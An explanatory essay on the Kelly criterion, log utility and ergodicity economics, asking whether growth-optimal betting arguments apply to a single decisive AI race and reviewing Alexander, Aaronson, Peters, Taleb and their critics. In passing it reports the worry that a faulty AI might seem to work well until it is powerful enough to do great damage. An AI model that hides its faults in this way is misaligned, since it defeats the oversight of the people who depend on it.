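# Do growth-optimal betting arguments apply to a single decisive AI race?

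## How the Kelly criterion sizes a bet

The Kelly criterion is a rule from gambling and investment theory for deciding how much of one's money to put on a favourable bet. A bettor who follows it never stakes everything on a bet that might lose, however good the odds. The question here is whether a company or government should also avoid staking everything on winning a decisive race for advanced AI, in which the winner gains lasting dominance and the losers get no later chance to catch up.

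AI developers already face a milder form of the problem. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, said that if growth is fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). He was talking about the size of a stake, the part of a decision-maker's resources exposed to loss. The theory of how large a stake should be starts with a much simpler gamble.

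### The best average and the usual result

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on it at even money, so a dollar on heads either wins or loses a dollar. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a dollar on heads has an expected profit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 cents. Each extra dollar staked adds 20 cents. A gambler who cares only about expected wealth therefore stakes everything in every round.

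Suppose this gambler starts with $100 and plays ten rounds. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so the expected final sum is about $619 ($100 × 1.2^10), the highest that any way of betting can give. The gambler has a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of winning all ten rounds and ending with $102,400. In the other 99.4% of cases, the coin lands tails at least once and the gambler ends with nothing. A loss that makes further bets impossible is called ruin.

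Staking 20% of current wealth in each round gives a much lower expected sum, $148. But the most likely result, six heads and four tails, leaves $122, the chance of finishing ahead is 63%, and even ten straight tails leave about $11. The criterion is named after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher in information theory, who made this comparison in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). In the paper, a gambler gets tips over an unreliable private wire. Kelly observed that staking everything on each tip maximizes expected capital, but that a gambler who does so indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

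### Where the 20% comes from

Kelly looked at the rate of growth instead of the average. Let the gambler stake the same fraction f of current wealth every time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so W wins and L losses together multiply it by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, in whatever order they come. Over a long run, about 60% of the rounds are wins. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average growth per round settles at

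g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best stake is at the top of this curve, where the slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f) = 0

Multiplying out gives 0.6 − 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.4f, so f = 0.2. At that stake, g is 0.0201, or compound growth of about 2% a round.

Stakes of 10% and 30% both give growth of about 1.5%, and a stake of roughly 39% gives none. Anyone who stakes more than that gets poorer over time on a coin that favours them, even though their expected wealth keeps rising with the stake. This happens because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. For example, $100 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% becomes $96.

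The gap between average and typical results widens as the game goes on. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) calculates both for 300 flips of this coin, starting with $25 and betting 20% of current wealth on each flip. Mean final wealth is about $3.2 million, while the median is $10,504. A few very lucky runs account for most of the mean.

In one experiment, 61 participants, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, each had $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Winnings were capped at $250. Betting a constant 10% to 20% of their balance on heads would have brought about 95% of them to the cap. Only 21% reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen people bet their whole balance on a single flip, some of them on tails.

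Some of those eighteen may have bet sensibly. Viswanathan (2016) showed in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* that betting up to 100% of the money in the game can be rational for a player who has wealth outside it. Losing $25 would not ruin someone with a salary. The fraction f has to be a fraction of everything the gambler owns or can draw on. That total is easy to count in a casino but much harder to count for a company with investors or a state with taxpayers.

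### The general formula

Few bets pay even money. Let p be the chance of winning and b the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, so that b is 1 for the coin. The same derivation then gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* gives the fraction of wealth to bet as the edge (the expected profit per dollar) divided by the odds b. If the result is zero or negative, the gambler bets nothing.

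Two bets with the same edge can have very different Kelly stakes. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn compares the coin with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, where a bet on six pays 5 to 1. A dollar bet on six also has an expected profit of 20 cents, but the formula gives a stake of only 4% of the bankroll, because the bet loses four times in five.

The size of the prize affects the stake only through b, and a larger b only shrinks the amount subtracted from p, so the stake never exceeds p. With a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth at even money and 56% when the prize is ten times the stake, and it approaches 60% as the prize grows. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the Kelly stake is at most a tenth of wealth, however large the prize.

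This is less timid than it may sound, since p can be close to one. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth. Pabrai put in 10%, and Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below 97.5% was right, partly because the probabilities might have been wrong. (Many investors stake a fixed part, such as half, of the Kelly amount, a practice known as fractional Kelly.)

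### Utility and the logarithm

The logarithm also has an older justification that does not depend on repeated bets. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of a 1738 Latin paper, describes a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. The advice differs because a ducat matters more to someone who has few.

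A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the decision-maker. Under expected utility theory, the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has. Adding up such gains produces a logarithm. Under this log utility, every doubling of resources adds the same utility, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million.

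Anyone with log utility who bets on the 60% coin only once will stake 20% of their wealth, because that maximizes 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), the same expression Kelly derived from long-run growth. They will never stake everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no prize can make up for that. Bernoulli drew the same conclusion, writing that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain."

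A person's cash may not be their whole wealth. Bernoulli counted the capacity to earn as part of a person's fortune, even a beggar's ability to beg, so only someone who is starving has nothing. Lynn similarly adds a reserve that the gambler never bets. The logarithm of wealth then stays finite even if the gambler loses all their cash, so betting all of it in a single round is no longer ruled out in every case. But a gambler who does this round after round still ends up with little but the reserve.

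More important, the logarithm is only one possible utility function. Economists compare utility functions by relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. For a utility function u of wealth w, it is −w·u″(w)/u′(w). When it is 0, utility is linear and an extra dollar always has the same value. When it is 1, utility is logarithmic and doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar to them. When it is 2, doubling their wealth cuts that value to a quarter. The table gives the best stake in a single bet with a 60% chance of winning, first at even money and then with a prize of 100 times the stake.

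| Utility function | Relative risk aversion | Best stake at even money | Best stake at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square root of wealth | 0.5 | 38% | 99.6% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 1 | 20% | 59.6% |
| Minus one over wealth | 2 | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters most for a contest with a huge prize. The best stake has a ceiling of p only under log utility. A gambler who is only somewhat bolder, with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, bets almost everything once the prize is large enough. With a risk aversion of 2, the best stake first rises with the prize, to about 22% when the prize is four or five times the stake. It then falls to 10% at 100 to 1 and towards zero beyond that, because even a small stake wins a lot when the prize is so large.

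Logarithmic utility is a reasonable guess at how people value wealth, though it may understate their aversion to risk. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others), mean relative risk aversion was 1 in economics, which matches logarithmic utility, and between 2 and 7 in finance. On the even-money coin, values from 2 to 7 imply stakes of 10% down to about 3%. However, the underlying studies infer risk aversion from consumption, so it would be a leap to apply their estimates to how a state values dominance over its rivals.

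### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. Kelly wrote that this reason has "nothing to do with the value function" attached to money, so the argument doesn't depend on the gambler's taste for risk. If two gamblers play a game that never ends, one staking the Kelly fraction and the other any different fixed fraction, then with probability one the Kelly gambler eventually gets ahead and stays ahead.

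The proof covered only rivals who divide their money the same way every time. Leo Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended it to rivals who change their stakes as they go. Breiman showed that if a rival's strategy does not come close to Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. He also showed that as a target sum becomes very large, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. People call the Kelly criterion growth-optimal because of these results, meaning that it gives the highest long-run rate of compound growth.

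Neither result settles what to do in a short game. Kelly conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, the answer depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. Breiman worked out the strategy that maximizes the chance of reaching a fixed sum in a fixed number of tosses. It differs from Kelly's, though Kelly's does nearly as well when there are many tosses. A gambler who must double his money on one last toss succeeds 60% of the time by staking everything, but cannot succeed by staking Kelly's 20%. The economist Paul Samuelson also objected for decades that maximizing the expected logarithm is right only for people whose utility is logarithmic. Ziemba and MacLean, who favour the criterion, accept this.

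### Three features of the casino

The growth argument relies on three conditions that are so common in gambling that a gambler might not notice them, but a race to advanced AI may meet none of them.

The Kelly criterion assumes that the bet recurs and that the winnings from one round can go into the next. Kelly listed reinvestment among the theory's essential requirements. In his example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected value. His winnings don't compound, so losing the dollar doesn't reduce what he can bet later. Ziemba and MacLean recommend the criterion for long series of bets, such as futures trading and horse racing.

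The derivation above held the probability of winning, p, at 60% while f varied. This fits Breiman's example, in which an infinitely wealthy friend will match any bet and the coin lands heads 60% of the time regardless of the stake. But a developer that spends more on a race presumably does so to raise its chance of winning, in which case p changes with f.

The Kelly criterion assumes that money a gambler doesn't bet keeps its value. A gambler who stakes 20% and loses still has the other 80%, which buys as much as it did before. Breiman modeled this by treating the reserve as one more bet, which always returns exactly the amount staked. In a decisive AI race, the value of a loser's reserve depends on what the winner does, and the winner might leave it worth very little.

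## The betting argument against staking everything on AI

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the Kelly criterion to AI in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2023. He was answering Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson had compared calls to shut down language models with the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The campaigners were certain they were saving the world, but in Aaronson's view they made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which contributed to climate change. He took this as a reason to distrust confident forecasts about frightening technologies.

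Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power, and he called technology in general "a great bet". People who invent fuels, refrigerants and medicines sometimes do harm, but a world that tries such things is far better off than one that never does. He disagreed with Aaronson about AI because of how much damage a failure could do, and he explained his reasoning with a casino analogy.

### The casino and the ten technologies

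A gambler in this casino can bet at even money on a coin flip, with a 75% chance of winning. If the gambler's utility is linear in money, betting everything on every flip gives the highest average utility. But after 50 flips, the gambler has a 99.999943% chance of having lost everything. The whole average comes from the one case in 1.8 million where all 50 flips win and each dollar becomes about $1.1 quadrillion, which is more money than exists in the world. The Kelly stake is half the gambler's wealth on each flip, which gives long-run growth of about 14% a flip.

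Alexander then imagined humanity trying ten technologies, each with an even chance of going well or badly. If all ten are like nuclear power, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If all ten are like AI, a single failure kills everyone, and the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. He thought AI was unlike other technologies because they fail in predictable and limited ways, while a faulty AI might seem to work well until it could do the most damage.

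In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developing a technology is a bet, with some chance of a large gain and some chance of a large loss.
2. When the technology could destroy the world, humanity is staking everything it has.
3. Nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good the odds.
4. A smaller stake is available.

If all four premises are true, humanity should choose the smaller stake. The last two need the most defence.

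### Should nobody ever stake everything?

The casino example shows that staking everything repeatedly leads to ruin, but not that staking everything once is a mistake. Several readers pointed out that a gambler whose utility is linear should, by definition, bet everything on every flip. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post on a discussion forum, presents a game with the same odds as Alexander's coin and argues from expected utility that most people would stake far too little on it.

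Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to reason this way about the whole world. One Astral Codex Ten reader recalled an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided that two Earths were worth twice as much as one. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the average number of Earths is about 1.22, and the chance that any are left is about 0.1%. Most people will take this as a reason to reject linear utility for civilizations, but rejecting it isn't enough to rule out ever staking everything.

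Alexander himself allowed exceptions. He wrote that every technology has some chance of destroying the world, and he gave the first vaccination a 0.000000001% chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody. He obviously didn't think this was a reason to forgo vaccines. But under log utility, if extinction counts as having nothing, even a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of it rules out the vaccine.

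Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. If extinction has a utility of 0 and the present world a utility of 1, accepting a risk of up to 2% means valuing a world with the answers at 1/0.98, or about 1.02. So a person who thinks extinction is terrible, but not infinitely terrible, will accept some risk up to a limit, and that limit rises with the value they place on the answers.

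The limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on the utility function. Someone with square-root utility would accept up to a 90% chance of losing everything for the chance to multiply their resources by a hundred. Running a civilization that way would be mad, but an absolute rule against staking everything requires log utility or something more cautious. Alexander doesn't hold the absolute rule himself, since he makes an exception for vaccines.

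### Is a smaller stake available?

On one flip of Alexander's coin, a gambler with square-root utility would choose to stake 80% of their wealth. If the only options are to bet everything or nothing, the same gambler bets everything. People who would never stake everything when they can bet any amount may still prefer that to not betting.

One reader asked whether there was any way to bet something between 0 and 100% on AI. Alexander came closest to an answer a month later in *Links For April 2023*, writing that ideally the world would go very slowly with AI for ten or twenty years, spend heavily on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), and then "take the plunge".

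Twenty careful years would presumably improve the odds, but the stake would be no smaller, because humanity would still lose everything if the plunge went wrong. The plan is to raise p, the chance of winning in the Kelly formula, and then bet everything. That may well be the right policy, but the Kelly criterion doesn't recommend it.

### From humanity to a racer

Alexander was writing about the risk AI itself poses to humanity. A company or government in a race can also lose to a rival, so its bet has at least three possible results: it wins, a rival wins, or the AI one of them builds is a catastrophe for everyone. The premise that the venture is a bet still holds, but the other three premises change.

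In a decisive race, a racer that is beaten could lose nearly everything, including money it never put into the race. So it may be staking everything no matter how little it spends. A rule against staking everything would then be little help, because every choice would break it.

Smaller stakes, however, are much easier to find. A company can spend half of its budget, whether or not the other half keeps its value, though it is hard to see what it would mean for humanity to build half of a world-ending AI.

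### Objections from readers

Some of Alexander's readers turned the argument round. Refusing a technology is the real 100% bet, one wrote, because a refusal is absolute, whereas development comes in degrees and leaves room for research into what might go wrong. (Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.)

This is wrong as a point about betting, because a gambler who bets nothing keeps what they have and misses only the possible winnings. But this is true only if what they have is safe to keep. Another reader described someone on their last night in Las Vegas who needs $2,000 for a plane ticket out of town, or local gangsters will very probably murder them. Betting everything is not such a bad decision for that person.

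Humanity may be in a milder version of the same position. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, wrote that even before counting AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, at far more than 2%. Alexander accepted that a world which never tries to build AI, and dies of something else in a century or two, is "pretty depressing", but he wanted only a delay. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Waiting twenty years then exposes humanity to about a 2% chance of extinction. If survival is all that matters, the wait is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI, for example through alignment research, by about two percentage points or more.

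One reader thought the Kelly criterion actually favours AI research, because the research is spread over many projects rather than started by a single decision. The chess program Stockfish, the image generator Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT were each a separate bet. A Kelly gambler stakes more as winnings grow, so by this reasoning developers should build a little, see how it goes, and build more if it goes well.

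This is good advice as long as each failure is survivable and people notice it in time. Alexander was worried about a system whose faults stay hidden until it is powerful, and a run of good results from chess programs and chatbots is weak evidence about such a system. A Kelly gambler also never stakes everything on the next bet because of a winning streak, since the fraction of the bankroll to bet stays the same unless the odds improve.

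Another reader objected that AI developers, unlike gamblers in a casino, can't just walk away, because someone else may build the technology anyway. Stopping everyone would mean convincing every major power to suppress it and assuring each that its rivals weren't continuing in secret. A different reader doubted that a government strong enough to slow AI down would use its power sensibly.

This is a serious objection for a single lab. Suppose a lab believes that the first advanced AI has a 10% chance of being catastrophic, whoever builds it. If the lab drops out, it still faces the same risk and gives up its share of the gains. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has even more reason to stay in the race.

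The weak point is "whoever builds it", because one developer's decision can change the risk for all of them. Aaronson reported that friends in the San Francisco Bay Area accused OpenAI of baiting Google into a race by teaming up with Microsoft, and of using up time that alignment research needed. If they were right, a lab that joins because the race is happening anyway also speeds it up. Alexander's advice was in any case for humanity, which has no rival. If the leading developers could agree to slow down, humanity could take a smaller stake, which no single lab can arrange alone. The difficulty of reaching such an agreement is a reason to doubt that the smaller stake is available, but it doesn't make the larger one wiser.

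Many readers complained about the 1,023 in 1,024 chance of extinction, which follows from the even odds that Alexander assumed. Aaronson gave about a 2% probability that the AI race would play a central part in the extinction of humanity, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving it. Ten bets with a 2% risk each would leave an 18% chance of extinction, which is appalling but far from near-certain, and nobody is proposing ten bets. Based on his estimates, Aaronson favoured going ahead with AI research "with extreme caution".

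Aaronson's position was not fixed, though. After OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* that the idea of treating AI with extreme caution was "far from absurd" and that he would support a pause in a world not so far from this one.

Readers also noted that opponents of nuclear power had been just as sure of their own alarming odds, and that experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude. The best reply is that this uncertainty is a poor reason to relax, because when estimates differ this much, the high ones largely determine the overall risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% faces an overall risk of about 10%, which is half the higher figure and a hundred times the lower one.

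But this reply depends on the probability of disaster and no longer uses the Kelly criterion. Alexander would let humanity stake everything if the chance of disaster were one in a hundred billion, but not if it were one in two. He can't use betting theory to decide where between them to set the limit. He has to weigh the risk against the prize and the dangers of waiting, which is what Aaronson was doing too.

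### Whose resources are staked

So far, "everything" has mostly meant everything humanity has. But the people who decide how hard to race are usually staking something else, and a bet that risks everything for one of them may be a small bet for another.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of making a lab four times as valuable and a 70% chance of bankrupting it, so that it returns $1.20 on average for each dollar. A founder whose whole fortune is in the lab would be staking all of it, while the Kelly formula gives a stake of less than 7% of wealth. An investor who has put 1% of their wealth into each of ten labs, all with independent projects of this kind, would lose at most a tenth of their wealth, with about a 3% chance of losing that much. The investor should want all ten labs to go ahead.

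An Astral Codex Ten reader argued that for start-ups in general, big venture capital investors have close to linear utility in the value of any one company. Their firms hold many companies, and the firms' owners hold other assets too, so the fate of a single company hardly matters to them. A chief executive who claims to bet more aggressively than the Kelly criterion recommends may just be trying to attract their money.

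Only one lab can win a decisive race, so the labs' fortunes are not independent. This makes diversifying even safer, because an investor with shares in every lab will own part of any winner. Such an investor may still welcome bold technical bets, but gains nothing when one lab spends money purely to get ahead of another. No portfolio protects against an AI that destroys the world, because every holding would be lost at once.

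Bankruptcy is ruin in the gambler's sense for the lab, but its engineers can find other jobs and others can buy its chips and ideas. A lab can also draw on its investors, much as a gambler can fall back on a salary. But investors are likely to stop funding the lab just when it needs them, after it has lost the race. A cautious lab should therefore count only the money it could still raise after a defeat, which may be very little in a decisive race.

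A government is unlikely to ruin itself by spending too much on AI, because it can raise taxes and borrow. Its danger is domination by another state, which could happen even if it spends nothing. Cutting the AI budget limits wasted spending but may expose the government to a greater loss. It can spread its money across several labs at home, as an investor would, but it can't buy a share in its rival's victory. So the advice to hold back, though sound for a lab that might go bankrupt, may be bad for a government.

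Humanity is in the worst position to gamble. One reader observed that until quite recently the world's regions had economies independent enough to serve as backups for one another, but today there is a single connected civilization and so only one "coin" to bet. Other readers suggested that people could take more risks with AI after settling several star systems, if they could confine the damage to one. Another replied that a sufficiently powerful AI might destroy all the settled systems.

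The results also have a different value for humanity than for a single state. Suppose that for every ten percentage points a state adds to its own chance of winning, it adds one point to the chance of a global catastrophe. Its leaders might consider this a good trade. For humanity, the ten points are mostly a transfer from one country to another, while the extra point of catastrophe is a pure loss. The exception is a race in which one side would use its dominance much better than the other, and each side is likely to believe it is in such a race.

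## Time averages, ensemble averages and a gamble taken once

In Alexander's casino, average wealth grows rapidly while nearly every gambler goes broke. The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have misunderstood this kind of gap between average and typical outcomes for three centuries. Under his approach, ergodicity economics, people should maximize how fast their own wealth grows over time rather than the average over possible outcomes. If he is right, the case for holding back doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk. That argument would be very useful in a decisive race if it also applies to a gamble taken only once.

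### A coin with two averages

Peters's standard example is a fair coin flip that adds 50% to a player's whole wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. A player who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one flip, or $105 on average. That average grows by another 5% with each further flip. This is the ensemble average, the mean result over many parallel copies of a gamble at one moment.

Two flips have four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are losses. A head and a tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. About half the flips in a long game are heads, so a typical player loses 10% every two flips, or about 5% a flip (the square root of 0.9 is 0.949). A single player's long-run growth rate is called the time average.

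Collins, a blogger on behavioural economics, simulated 10,000 people who each flipped the coin 100 times. Their mean wealth at the end was $16,697 and their median wealth was 52 cents. A player needed at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and 86% finished with less than they started with. The richest player held 70% of all the money. When Collins extended the game to 1,000 flips, even the mean fell to $24. The theoretical mean is over $150 sextillion, but it depends on winning streaks so rare that none of the 10,000 players had one.

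When the two averages agree, physicists call the quantity ergodic. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, give the example of gas in a chamber, where the average velocity of all the molecules at one instant can equal the average velocity of a single molecule over a long period. In the coin game, wealth is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is, because each flip adds either 0.405 (ln 1.5) or −0.511 (ln 0.6) to the logarithm, however rich the player is. The mean of those two numbers is −0.053, and any one player's average change per flip approaches the same value over many flips.

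The stake is too large, as it was with overbetting on the 60% coin. Each flip puts 40% of the player's wealth at risk, whereas the Kelly stake at these odds is 10%, which would give growth of about 0.6% a flip.

### Growth instead of utility

Mainstream economics uses the player's utility function to explain a refusal to play. Under log utility, for example, the coin is worth less than a sure $100 to someone who has only $100. Peters thinks the refusal can be explained without psychology. In a passage that Collins quotes from *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), he objected that expected utility theory treats people as if they could interact with copies of themselves in parallel universes, though nobody can collect a luckier copy's winnings.

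Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, proposed redefining rationality as maximizing the time-average growth of wealth. Their method needs no utility function, but it does need a "dynamic", a description of how one gamble leads to the next.

Whether a repeated gamble is worth taking depends on how its results accumulate. Suppose that heads always adds $50 and tails always removes $40, whatever the player has, and that the player may run up debts. The player then gains about $5 a flip on average and is likely to be several thousand dollars ahead after 1,000 flips, so the game is worth playing. Peters and Gell-Mann call this additive repetition. When each result multiplies wealth, as with the original coin, the repetition is multiplicative. Maximizing growth then means maximizing the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did.

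They accept the ensemble average in one case, when a large group shares its resources. If 10,000 people each flip the coin once and divide the proceeds, everyone almost certainly gets within $2 of $105. Collins describes a biological version in which heads gives a parent 1.5 children on average and tails 0.6. The population grows by about 5% a generation if every child later flips its own coin, but it eventually dies out if all the descendants share a single coin. A decisive race is more like the shared coin, since rivals can't pool the results of many independent races.

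### One flip

Now suppose the coin will be flipped only once. The player will end up with $150 or $60, and will never experience growth of −5%. Peters's theory would favour playing if this flip were the first of many additive ones, and refusing if it were the first of many multiplicative ones. The flip has the same possible results in both cases, so the advice depends entirely on what happens afterwards.

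Peters and Gell-Mann call a gamble outside any dynamic "ill-conceived" and write that their methods "produce little insight into the situations it may represent." Their example of a true one-off is a coin toss after which the player, who doesn't believe in an afterlife, drops dead. Later work by the same school is consistent with this. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou concede that luck decides any finite sequence, and they recommend growth-optimal behaviour for situations where the passage of time reduces uncertainty. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues note that most laboratory studies of risk use one-off lotteries. They say these lotteries have no clear dynamic, so the theory can't predict how people should treat them.

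Meder and colleagues seem to go further, writing that the optimality of growth-maximizing behaviour does not depend on the timescale. This is true for a player in the middle of a long game, who should follow the same rule on every flip, but it doesn't give someone with a single flip a reason to adopt the rule.

Peters and Gell-Mann have a good reason to think true one-off gambles are rare. People who lose their house go on living, and they can't bet the house again. A company or state that loses a decisive race also still exists in some form, so the race may be just one step on a longer path.

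A one-time event has little effect on a long-run average. If a state loses 90% of its resources in a single disaster and otherwise grows by 3% a year, the disaster lowers its average growth over 1,000 years by only about 0.23 percentage points, and by less over a longer period. Taken literally, the time-average criterion therefore gives almost no weight to a catastrophe, as long as growth resumes afterwards.

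A decisive race might instead change growth permanently. Suppose the winner's resources grow by 5% a year from then on and the loser's by 1%. The time average then depends on who wins, even in the long run. To decide how much to risk, a racer has to weight the two growth rates by their probabilities. This means averaging over possible futures, which Peters wanted to avoid.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) that betting once is a different decision from betting 50 or 100 times, and that economists know this. He would take a single flip that wins $50 or loses $40 if his $100 were spare cash, but a farmer whose last $100 is meant for seed is in a different position. Under log utility, anyone with more than $200 should accept the flip. As with Bernoulli's lottery ticket, the answer depends on what the player already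 has, even if the bet is never repeated.

### Taleb on ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, admires Peters's work. He makes a related claim in his essay *The Logic of Risk Taking*, writing that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses" (quoted in HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems*, 2021).

Ruin is a different problem from slow decline. The 50%/40% coin never ruins anyone outright, since tails leaves 60% of what the player had. Taleb's principle therefore doesn't apply to a single flip that ends with $150 or $60. It would apply if tails took everything. Peters and Gell-Mann would also object to that coin if it were flipped repeatedly and the gains and losses compounded, because a player with nothing can't recover.

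*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) gives the fuller argument. If a tiny risk of ruin is acceptable today because it is small, the same reasoning makes it acceptable tomorrow. Someone who keeps taking such risks, treating each as a one-off, will eventually be ruined with probability one. The paper concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

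The mathematics is right when the same risk is repeated endlessly. If each exposure carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and more than 99% after 50,000. But the calculation doesn't show that a single exposure will inevitably end in ruin, or that no one should take it.

Taleb's argument is much stronger against a habit of gambling than against a single gamble. It applies to people who excuse each gamble as an exception, and governments and AI companies may well be among them. But sometimes the reason for taking a risk won't come up again. A patient who will certainly die without an operation should accept a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and accepting it doesn't commit the patient to further operations.

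The patient risks ruin either way, and so may a racer in a decisive race. Minimizing the probability of ruin is a better rule than banning any risk of it, but following that rule requires comparing probabilities.

Taleb and his co-authors exempt ordinary natural variations, which they treat as having practically no chance of causing ruin because the earth has survived trillions of them over three billion years. Advanced AI has no such record, so they could reasonably demand much stronger evidence of its safety. The long-run theorem doesn't settle the separate question of how much risk to accept once that evidence is available.

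### The economists' objections

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) is the most direct reply to Peters. It points out that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and that this ranking can apply to a choice one person makes once, even if nobody receives the average utility. The classic justifications derive the theory from conditions on consistent choice, without using parallel universes or averages over time. So Peters was wrong to say that the theory assumes ergodicity.

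They also give a counterexample to maximizing growth. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance in each round of multiplying wealth by ten, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. B has the lower average growth rate because its rare disaster is so extreme. Yet it gives the person a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it.

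The example works without the absurd number. If the disaster in B were the loss of everything, B's expected logarithmic growth would be minus infinity and A would still rank higher. Peters could fairly answer that B probably does end in disaster over tens of thousands of rounds. But there are only three rounds, and a person who chooses near-certain poverty because of what would happen in rounds that will never be played is making a mistake.

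They also object that a growth rate requires a quantity that grows, and many outcomes people care about have none. In an AI race, dominance over a rival or the loss of self-government would have to be converted into an amount of wealth before anyone could calculate a growth rate. That conversion involves judging how much each outcome is worth, which is what a utility function represents.

Peters answered in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). A commenter on Gelman's blog quoted him as writing, "I'm not sure where the disagreement lies", and thought this was no answer. The mathematics is largely undisputed, since growth-maximizing choices under multiplicative repetition match those of log utility. The dispute is over whether the repetition makes those choices rational for everybody.

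Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on an investor's choice between a risky fund and a safe account. The growth-optimal share in the risky fund is

(μ − r)/σ²

where μ is the fund's expected return, r the safe return and σ the fund's volatility. Expected utility theory, with a standard family of utility functions, divides this by the investor's relative risk aversion. The answers match only when risk aversion is 1, an objection that Samuelson had long made to the Kelly criterion.

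Suppose the fund returns four percentage points more than the safe account, with 20% volatility. The growth-optimal investor puts all their money into the fund, while an investor with a risk aversion of 4 puts in a quarter of theirs. In Toda's model, the fund has a 54% chance of beating the safe account over one year and an 84% chance over a century. The long run can therefore be longer than a lifetime, and a cautious investor isn't making an error by disliking those odds.

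More harshly, Toda argues that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to be a science. He says it has no evident answer for someone who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. That is a gap, but calling the theory "pseudoscience" goes too far, because it predicts specific values of risk aversion in specific games, and experiments could have refuted them.

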